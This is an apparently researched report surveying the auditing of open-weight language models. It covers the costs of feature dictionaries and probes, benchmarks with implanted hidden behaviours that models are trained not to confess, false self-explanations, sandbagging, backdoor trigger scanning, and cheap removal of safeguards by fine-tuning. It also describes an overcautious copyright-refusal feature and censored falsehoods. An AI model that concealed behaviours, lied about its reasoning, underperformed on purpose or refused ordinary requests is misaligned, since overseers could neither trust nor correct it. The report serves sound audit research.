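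Most of the saving for auditors comes from better methods and other people's published work. Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in cost. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell by a factor of 1.6, from $4.44 an hour in the third quarter of 2024 to $2.80 in March 2026. But one-year contract prices rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

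These figures leave out skilled labour and failed attempts. At first, chanind-goodfire's eleven number formats all hit the same limit on dictionary size, so the low-precision formats seemed to save no memory. This was due to a bug in which a few small quantities in 32-bit format forced the largest table in the computation into 32 bits as well. Fixing it cut peak memory from about 43 to 22 gibibytes. Someone without the experience to find such a bug would have rented more chips or given up.

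### Why complete coverage stays expensive

A single affordable dictionary covers one place in one layer, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. One dictionary per layer, each with a million entries and trained on 16 billion tokens, would cost about $60,000 to $78,000, and three per layer would triple that. The actual cost would be somewhat lower because one run of the model can supply activations for all the layers. That is still a lot to spend on inspecting one of the smallest models that people use.

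Spending more on each dictionary also brings diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted this law to the results:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

L is the reconstruction error, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1. C is the computing that goes into the dictionary, as a fraction of the computing for GPT-4's pretraining. The 0.09 is a floor that remains at any budget, and the second term is the reducible error. To halve the reducible error, the budget has to grow by a factor r such that r^(−0.084) = 1/2, which gives:

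r = 2^(1/0.084) ≈ 3,800

The table starts with a budget of one billionth of GPT-4's pretraining and halves the reducible error three times.

| Budget as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| About four millionths | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 1.5% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 56 times | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The last row is pure extrapolation, but it shows why more computing alone can't produce a near-perfect dictionary. Many organisations can afford the first halving, but the third would take far more computing than GPT-4 did.

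Gao and colleagues point out most of the law's weaknesses. They call this way of fitting "arguably unprincipled", because a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily without its directions being more useful. The smallest dictionaries didn't follow the trend. The researchers also don't know what the floor of 0.09 consists of, though noise in the activations is one possibility. The factor of 3,800 therefore doesn't measure what it takes to understand a model twice as well. Other measures, such as how well the dictionary recovers concepts that researchers expect to find, also improved with size.

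Two further results in the same work make full coverage harder. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens a dictionary needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries. At that rate, a dictionary with ten times as many entries would need about 4.5 times as many tokens and therefore about 45 times as much compute.

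Better training methods can help where larger budgets don't. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million entries were in use after training. Their own changes left 7% of entries unused in a dictionary of 16 million. Such improvements could make the law's constants outdated, but they would have to be very large to offset a factor of 3,800.

### The price of a probe and of a removal

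Google DeepMind notes that probing and steering with a single direction are both cheap compared with training a suite of dictionaries. A probe for one layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one for each number in the activation and one for the offset. The dictionary for the same layer has about 130,000 times as many. A probe can learn from a few thousand labelled examples, while a dictionary needs hundreds of millions of tokens. For a small model, the computing for a probe should cost less than a dollar, and writing and labelling the examples may cost more.

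When someone can already label a property, a probe on the model's raw activations is cheaper than a dictionary and may also work better. In chanind-goodfire's 113 tasks, probes on Gemma's raw activations scored 0.93, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes limited to a few dictionary entries scored between 0.77 and 0.79. The main reason to pay for a dictionary is that the auditor may use it to find something nobody thought to label.

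People can easily label refusal, so attackers don't need a dictionary to find it. Direction-based refusal removal looks for one known pattern, so the computation it needs is closer to a probe's than to a dictionary's. Fine-tuning costs more but is still cheap. Casper and colleagues write that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars even if a model can withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps. Most models withstand far fewer, so their safeguards should cost less to remove.

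| Task | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|
| Probe for one known property of a small model | Under $1 |
| Removing safeguards by fine-tuning | Tens of dollars |
| Million-entry dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 500 million tokens | Tens of dollars |
| The same dictionary, 16 billion tokens | Thousands of dollars |
| Such a dictionary for each of the 26 layers | Tens of thousands of dollars |

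Casper and colleagues don't tie their estimate of the fine-tuning cost to a particular model size, and they are unsure whether collecting suitable training data is a serious obstacle. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs many chips just to run, which raises the cost for both attackers and auditors. But an attacker who spends ten times the estimate still pays only hundreds of dollars, far less than the cost of detailed dictionaries for every layer.

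Attackers can also share their work, as publishers of dictionaries do. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Someone who downloads one of these models pays nothing for the removal and can use it immediately, whereas someone who downloads a dictionary still has to do the audit.

### Searching for an unknown fault

A person who removes refusals knows what to look for and can easily check the result by counting how many harmful requests the model now answers. An auditor looking for anything wrong with a model has no such target, because the fault might be a political bias, a hidden instruction or a habit that nobody has described before. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the search may have been too short.

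A dictionary gives the auditor a list to search, but the list is very long. One set of dictionaries for Qwen3-8B has about 2.4 million entries across the model's 36 layers. At one minute per entry, reading them all would take about 39,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work.

Language models can write the descriptions instead, and Google DeepMind tests each description by asking a model to predict from it which texts activate the entry. Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 check that descriptions weren't too broad, and used a cheaper method that describes entries only as short patterns of words.

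In practice, auditors narrow the search by starting from something suspicious. The Qwen Team found the entry behind the stray Chinese quickly because it had a faulty answer and could rank the entries active on it. Without such an answer, the auditor first has to find a text that triggers the fault. If it appears in a fraction p of texts, the number of texts n needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once satisfies:

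(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

An auditor needs about 300,000 texts to be likely to see a fault that appears in one text out of 100,000. At 500 tokens each, that is 150 million tokens, which a small model can process for about a dollar. Recognising a faulty text among them costs more.

The effort required depends mostly on whether the target is known in advance. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can train a probe for it with no more effort than it takes to remove refusals. An attacker looking for an unknown weakness would face the same long search as an auditor looking for an unknown fault. Refusals are easy to remove because developers deliberately train models to refuse, and attackers know the behaviour is there.

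Cheaper dictionaries narrow the gap between the cost of inspection and the cost of removal, because auditors use them and attackers don't need them. They do less to reduce the time auditors need to judge what they find. Auditors also have to wait for someone to decide to make a free dictionary, while people can try to remove a new model's refusals on the day of its release. Qwen-Scope doesn't cover models after Qwen3.5, so an auditor of Qwen3.8-27B has to rely on other suites, such as the one trained on code.

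## Whether looking inside finds what questioning a model misses

When auditors don't know what they are looking for, varied questioning has so far uncovered more hidden behaviours than reading a model's activations. Feature dictionaries have added little in most controlled tests. Internal access is more useful to auditors who already suspect something specific. For example, a probe can separate a true denial from a false one even when both use the same words.

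### Planting a fault to score an audit

Nobody knows all the faults in a real model, so researchers can't measure what share of them an audit has found. They instead score auditing tools on models with implanted behaviours, counting how often an investigator identifies the behaviour with and without each tool.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the subject or the user. One model leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic employees only praise.

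The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented reports that describe the behaviour.

Models trained like this often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to collect confessions and another model to rewrite those replies without the confession. They then trained some models to imitate the rewritten replies. For the rest they used KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions, and these models revealed less. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

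The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model working as an agent. It could chat with the test model over many turns and set its standing instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because even if one was right, an auditor would still have to work out which. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

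### What each tool added

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, and each changes the format of the text that the model continues:

- Text completion (58.0%) drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- User sampling (53.2%) has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
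- Prefilling (51.6%) supplies the first words of the model's answer.

A helper model wrote a wide range of inputs for each of these three tools. Without the helper, the tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat, so the variety of the inputs mattered at least as much as the unusual format.

Ordinary chat websites don't offer these formats, but anyone who runs an open-weight model controls all of its input text. Open weights can therefore help auditors even if they never look at the model's activations.

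The investigator also tried five white-box tools: two forms of steering, a feature dictionary, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts an activation partway through the model into the words the model would be most likely to output if the computation stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

These tools helped on only one kind of test model. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but success stayed at about 34% on the matching transcript-trained models. On KTO-trained models, the investigator did 3.5 points worse with white-box tools when the models were trained on documents, and 3.8 points worse when they were trained on transcripts. The dictionary and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model,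 and steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

The black-box gains also varied between groups of models. With the helper, text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest group. On transcript-trained models with KTO, none of the 12 added tools beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer or attacker who hid a behaviour this well would probably defeat both approaches, at least against an investigator of this quality.

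The dictionary did best on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation only when someone mentions specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this once in 16 attempts. With the dictionary it succeeded eight times, because entries about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model, and two prompting methods, text completion and prefilling, led to 15 each.

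### From a clue to a diagnosis

A tool can produce a good clue without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the investigator never used it. Other tools distracted it. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those instead of on questions that would have worked.

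The hardest step was turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One test model writes programs that return the expected answers to a problem's tests without solving the problem. The dictionary showed closely related entries, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this trick. The investigator also misread black-box evidence in this way. Summaries of conversations with another model directly described its rising enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for flattery.

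A better investigator might close some of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator here, was far from the best model available when the benchmark came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help. Three of four human teams, whose methods included dictionaries, found a hidden objective in an earlier game of this kind. The dictionary results therefore measure what this investigator could do with dictionaries and don't prove that the information was missing.

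### When a model explains itself falsely

Another weakness of such comparisons is that, if good questioning would have revealed the behaviour anyway, a white-box tool may seem to help only because it led the investigator to ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) presents a test that controls how much questioning can reveal.

They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow secret decision rules. A model receives ten facts, for instance about a car, and answers yes or no to whether to buy it. The rule uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a false one. In one example, the rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the level of risk, but the false explanation cites the user's authorisation and trust score.

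The investigator sees ten cases with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool. It must then predict the model's answers to 90 further cases. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much the tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of cases and answers already seen, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach using the information in brackets. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

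If the tool only repeats what the answers and the explanation already revealed, I and the possible gain are both zero. A gain of five points requires √(½ · I) to be at least 0.05, so I must be at least 0.005 nats. That is very little information, so the limit mainly rules out gains from redundant tools. The limit applies only to a perfect predictor. A real investigator may benefit from seeing known information in a clearer form, or may fail to use new information.

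The table gives the accuracy of the predictions in per cent, averaged over all the rules. Guessing would score about 50.

| Given to the investigator besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
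| Dictionary entries | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Asking a model is the best method when it explains itself truthfully. When it explains itself falsely or not at all, gradient-based methods add roughly three to five points. Dictionaries from the free Gemma Scope suite gave no reliable gain in any of the three conditions.

A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Let Δ be the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", and let e be the list of numbers that represents one token of the input. The importance of a fact is then

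importance = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂e‖

with the sum running over the tokens that state the fact. If the rule ignores a car's colour, changing the colour barely moves Δ and the importance is close to zero. Relevance patching is a refinement of this idea.

Dictionaries and the logit lens detect facts that a model represents, whether or not its decision depends on them. A model that reads "colour: red" represents the colour red even if colour doesn't affect its decision. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring what made the importance scores vary. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation for relevance patching but only 2.3% for the logit lens, where 46.8% came from which fact it was. Scores based on dictionary entries were no better than chance at picking out the facts that the rule used. The explanation is convincing for these models, because the researchers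 knew every rule exactly.

The gradient methods have a modest advantage. A simple program that took a vote among all the short rules consistent with the ten answers scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions without internal access, though it was unfairly helped by being given the kind of rule to look for. Internal access helped most when answers were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points in the conditions without a true explanation. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend 25.5 hours trying 78 variations of the investigator, and the best gained only one or two more points.

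### Making a model describe its own training

The highest-scoring tool on AuditBench changes the model instead of reading its activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted a known behaviour in each of hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any of these copies describe its implanted behaviour. The adapter also worked on models that were not used to train it.

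The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of attempts with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best activation-reading tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead over the best black-box method may be only one percentage point. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, even though their developers had trained them not to confess.

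The adapter also gave a useful signal where ten other detection methods had failed. In an earlier game, a team had trained two models to hide their abilities by underperforming on tests. With the adapter, these models described such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for misaligned models that did not underperform. The difference is a reason to investigate further, but false reports are too common to conclude from it that a model is hiding its abilities.

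Adapters are better suited to auditing modified models than new ones. When Shenoy and colleagues implanted a behaviour in a model after training the adapter, the adapter described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the adapter, the rate was 8% to 10%. An outsider auditing a developer's new release is in the second situation.

The adapter also tends to reveal a model's odd habits rather than the reason for them. One test model has 52 such habits, all serving a hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated scorer used in its training. The adapter brought out 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never the aim.

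A different tool has had some success with that aim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who couldn't see a similar test model's training data found its hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool, and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

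This is good evidence that activations can reveal a motive that other methods usually miss, although most audits still failed. The tool did not help auditors find significantly more of the habits, and its descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Dictionaries trained on the same general text gave no reliable benefit. Auditors who could search the right part of the training data found the documents behind the aim almost immediately, which supports Ai2's point that weights alone are not enough for some audits.

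### How the test model was made

All these results come from behaviours that researchers implanted, usually through brief training on one subject. Such training can leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters by implanting the same behaviours in different ways.

The researchers used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each one, they adjusted the training until the different versions showed the behaviour about equally often. An investigator then used activation oracles to compare the altered models with their originals. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it only by imitating another model's answers.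 Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, also tended to make it harder to find. Dictionaries gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

AuditBench may therefore overstate how well white-box tools find real faults. It could also understate this, because careless training can damage a test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models. The models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on a standard test of conversation, but only 47% as high on the naturalness of their written reasoning. They then trained models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so damage to the models may explain some of its failure in the original test.

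They also built 163 medical test models with a bias about patients' sex, age or race. All three white-box tools they tried helped auditors find the racial bias, but steering made auditors worse at finding the age bias. These relationships are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage caused the differences. Still, their results, like the earlier ones, suggest that a tool's score on one set of test models is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

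### Behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues published a test on natural behaviour in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). An investigator model read responses to real users' prompts and picked out odd ones. For each one, it edited the prompt, collected new responses and measured whether the oddity remained.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

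Thousands of such experiments supplied questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by 15 points or less. Opus made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with a dictionary, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder as well.

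None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. They also didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google, or help after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool. It is therefore unlikely that the tools failed because the predictor was weak.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools did better on implanted behaviours because the signs of those behaviours stand out. If a model has been trained to keep a word secret, that word may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something that looks ordinary in the prompt, such as the name "max". The tools typically described both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated a causal link in only 0.6%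 of cases.

The finding is narrower than it may seem. Opus was shown the odd behaviour and only had to judge a proposed cause, so the test doesn't measure how well tools find unseen behaviours. It also leaves out steering and other interventions, because they would come too close to running the experiment. And it covers only causes that someone can test by editing a prompt, while auditors most need internal tools where no such check exists. Even so, the investigations show how useful black-box work can be. Each one found and tested a cause without reading any activations, and cost about $1 to $2.

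Another problem with activation oracles is that they may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains. An oracle would then get many questions right without revealing anything that an auditor couldn't learn by reading the conversation.

### When auditors have a suspicion

Probes avoid some of these difficulties because they are trained to detect something chosen in advance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to recognise statements that a model represents as false. They used 163,016 conversations, most with an earlier message that contradicts the final answer, so that the labels did not depend on guessing what the model believed.

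They then took two test models that gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the conversations were identical in structure. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. The denial alone could not have exposed the lying model, though other questions might have. This is the clearest evidence that a model's internals can contain information its answers leave out.

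An auditor must still think of the right goal to ask about. Lies may also be rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials were false, the probe would catch 94 of them at these error rates but also flag 297 honest denials, so only about one in four flagged denials would be false.

Published scores can hide this problem. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. A probe reproduced in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) had a slightly lower AUC, 0.963, yet caught 86.7% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate on a different test. Auditors need to know what share of cases a probe catches at the false-alarm rate they can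 accept.

Probes also work better on narrow targets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single probe for deception improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. Hollinsworth and colleagues got broader coverage with more varied data and more complex probes, so the limit may partly reflect how researchers built earlier probes. They describe the results of direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed.

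Access to the weights gives auditors another way to test a suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They calculate

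R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The fraction matters, because with too few weights no model learns anything, and with too many every model does.

In five pairs of small test models, this method distinguished the model with a hidden behaviour from its control, which ten prompting attacks could not do. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviour clearly. More importantly, it worked on behaviour that nobody had implanted. An earlier large search had found prompts to which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B responds with false claims of having run code. With 5% of the adapter's weights in training, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that the search had not found.

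The auditor needs to know what the behaviour might be, but not which prompts trigger it. The method therefore complements questioning, which often fails because nobody tries the right prompt. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They note that closed providers could adapt their fine-tuning services to offer it, which would let auditors use it without the weights.

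## What outsiders have found inside released models

An outsider can show that a released model has a particular fault but can't tell how many others remain. This makes outside audits harder to judge than tests such as AuditBench, where the behaviours to be found were implanted and are already known. Audits of released models have still found political censorship, a refusal habit that the auditors hadn't suspected, and preference training that weakened a model's safeguards. Anyone who asked the right question could have seen most of these faults in the models' answers. Internal access mainly helped auditors work out what to ask, or find the cause of a fault they already knew about.

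### Censorship in Chinese models

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to list every subject that a model refuses to discuss. They tested models including DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning. They wrote the first words of its reasoning, which few closed services allow, so that it would continue a list of forbidden topics. They used each new topic to start another list, and did not read the model's activations. They counted a topic as refused only if the model failed on at least three of six requests about it, which excluded most invented entries.

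They first tested the method on Tulu 3 8B, a model whose safety training data is public. It found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that the data teaches the model to refuse, compared with 77% when they asked the model to list them. The difference was far more important for DeepSeek-R1-70B, which listed ordinary subjects such as fraud and weapons when asked directly but left out the politically sensitive ones. The method's longer search found refusals about Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system.

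An auditor who already suspected censorship could have found it with ordinary questions. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) did this with a large set of prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censors but other models answer. The search by Rager and colleagues was useful because it didn't need a list of suspected topics.

It also exposed a fault that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had missed in its own product. Perplexity had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove the censorship, and found none left when it tested the model on a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues ran the model in two forms, one with its weights stored as 16-bit numbers and the other with them rounded to 8 bits, a common way to save memory. The 8-bit form refused to discuss ten groups of topics that the 16-bit form discussed freely. Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit form, but its online service behaved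 much like the 8-bit form, and one of its engineers confirmed that the service used that form. The problem was gone by 8 April 2025.

Qwen3 often answers sensitive questions with falsehoods, which, unlike a refusal, don't show the user that something is missing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests two Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and checks their answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge that their false answers concealed.

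The researchers got more truthful answers by dropping the chat format, by showing the model honest answers to unrelated questions, or by fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. The strongest methods also worked on the full DeepSeek R1 and on a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, but no method eliminated the false answers. When asked to judge its own answers, the censored model detected falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Probes of the model's activations, trained on unrelated statements, were about as accurate and cost less, but they revealed little that questioning had missed.

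### Finding a trait by comparing two models

In 2025 Goodfire trained two dictionaries on the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Most researchers can't run a model that large, so the company also published databases of the texts that activate each entry most strongly. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes entries for behaviours such as backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. It also reports that amplifying some entries too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour before its answers became incoherent.

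It doesn't report any political trait, although R1 censors political subjects. One likely reason is that Goodfire trained the dictionaries on reasoning and mathematics. Another is that a dictionary doesn't show which of its entries are unusual, so an entry about China may represent only the topic and not a political trait.

Comparing a model with a second one can narrow the search. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a small DeepSeek model. Both researchers were outsiders to these developers, but they have ties to Anthropic, another AI company.

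The researchers ran each pair of models on the same web pages and conversations and recorded activations from the middle layers. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched up the corresponding passages before training a joint dictionary, called a crosscoder, on 100 million pairs of activations. Each shared entry in the dictionary has one score and a separate direction for each model.

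In an ordinary crosscoder, training favours shared entries, because an entry that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some entries for each model. Leaving out the baselines, the reconstructions are:

x̂_A = S_A z_S + P_A z_A

x̂_B = S_B z_S + P_B z_B

The scores z_S belong to the shared entries, whose directions are S_A in the first model and S_B in the second. The scores z_A and z_B belong to the reserved entries, whose directions are P_A and P_B. Apart from a small technical term, training minimizes the combined error:

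‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

Suppose both models process a question about the Tiananmen Square protests. Shared entries for China, protests and 1989 can account for much of both activations. If Qwen's activation also contains a pattern that pushes its answer towards the government's position, and Llama's has no counterpart, Qwen's reserved entries can capture that pattern. Nobody has to name the trait or write a question that tests for it, as long as the text covers the subject often enough that leaving out the pattern would noticeably increase the error.

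A language model described each reserved entry from the texts that activated it, and the researchers picked out those that looked worrying. They steered the models with these entries to see whether the behaviour changed. To check that an entry was exclusive to one model, they also used a separately trained linear map to translate its direction into the other model and compared the effects.

One Qwen entry controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, but it produced propaganda when the researchers amplified the entry and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. Other entries covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had an entry for American exceptionalism that turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 test prompts, the main Chinese and American entries each had a strong effect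 in their own model and almost none in the other.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find ideological entries because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues, but they did not expect to find an entry in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright concerns. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually invented the text it was supposed to reproduce.

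This is the best example so far of auditors using a dictionary to find something in a released model that they hadn't thought to ask about. The comparison gave them the idea to look for the refusal, but anyone who asked gpt-oss for a copyrighted text might have seen it through ordinary prompting.

The method also produces many false leads. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of the reserved entries didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for a first screening. The results also depend partly on chance. When they trained the Llama–Qwen dictionary three times from different random starting points, the broad Communist Party entry appeared every time, but the American entry and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two runs. And because the method is designed to find differences, it can miss a fault that both models share.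 If both models had the same censorship, it might appear among the shared entries, which nobody would check.

### Whether comparing answers would do as well

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used two methods to compare two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped the notes and had each group summarised. In the second, they passed the answers through a third model with a dictionary and looked for entries that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

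The methods were about equally good at predicting differences in new answers, but the language model usually gave more useful descriptions. For example, both methods detected a change between two versions of Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The language model identified more use of tables to organise information, while the dictionary method identified more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Google hadn't documented the change, and both methods detected it without access to the model's weights.

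Neither method found the hidden trait in a test version of Gemma 2 that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. The dictionary was applied only to finished answers, so the result isn't evidence against comparing the models' own activations. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have exposed the assumption.

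Such cases are the strongest argument for comparing features, but the main findings of Jiralerspong and Bricken all concern behaviour that prompting can bring out. No one has yet shown that a feature comparison can find a trait in a released model that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

### Scanning for hidden triggers

Ordinary questions are least likely to reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models are more exposed to backdoors than closed ones because many people often modify them, and any of those people could add one.

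Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs a model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. The scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a poisoned model often writes out some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then gives each candidate string a score:

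L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is in the prompt. The factors γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers to a set of simple questions.

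The method detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. An approximate trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

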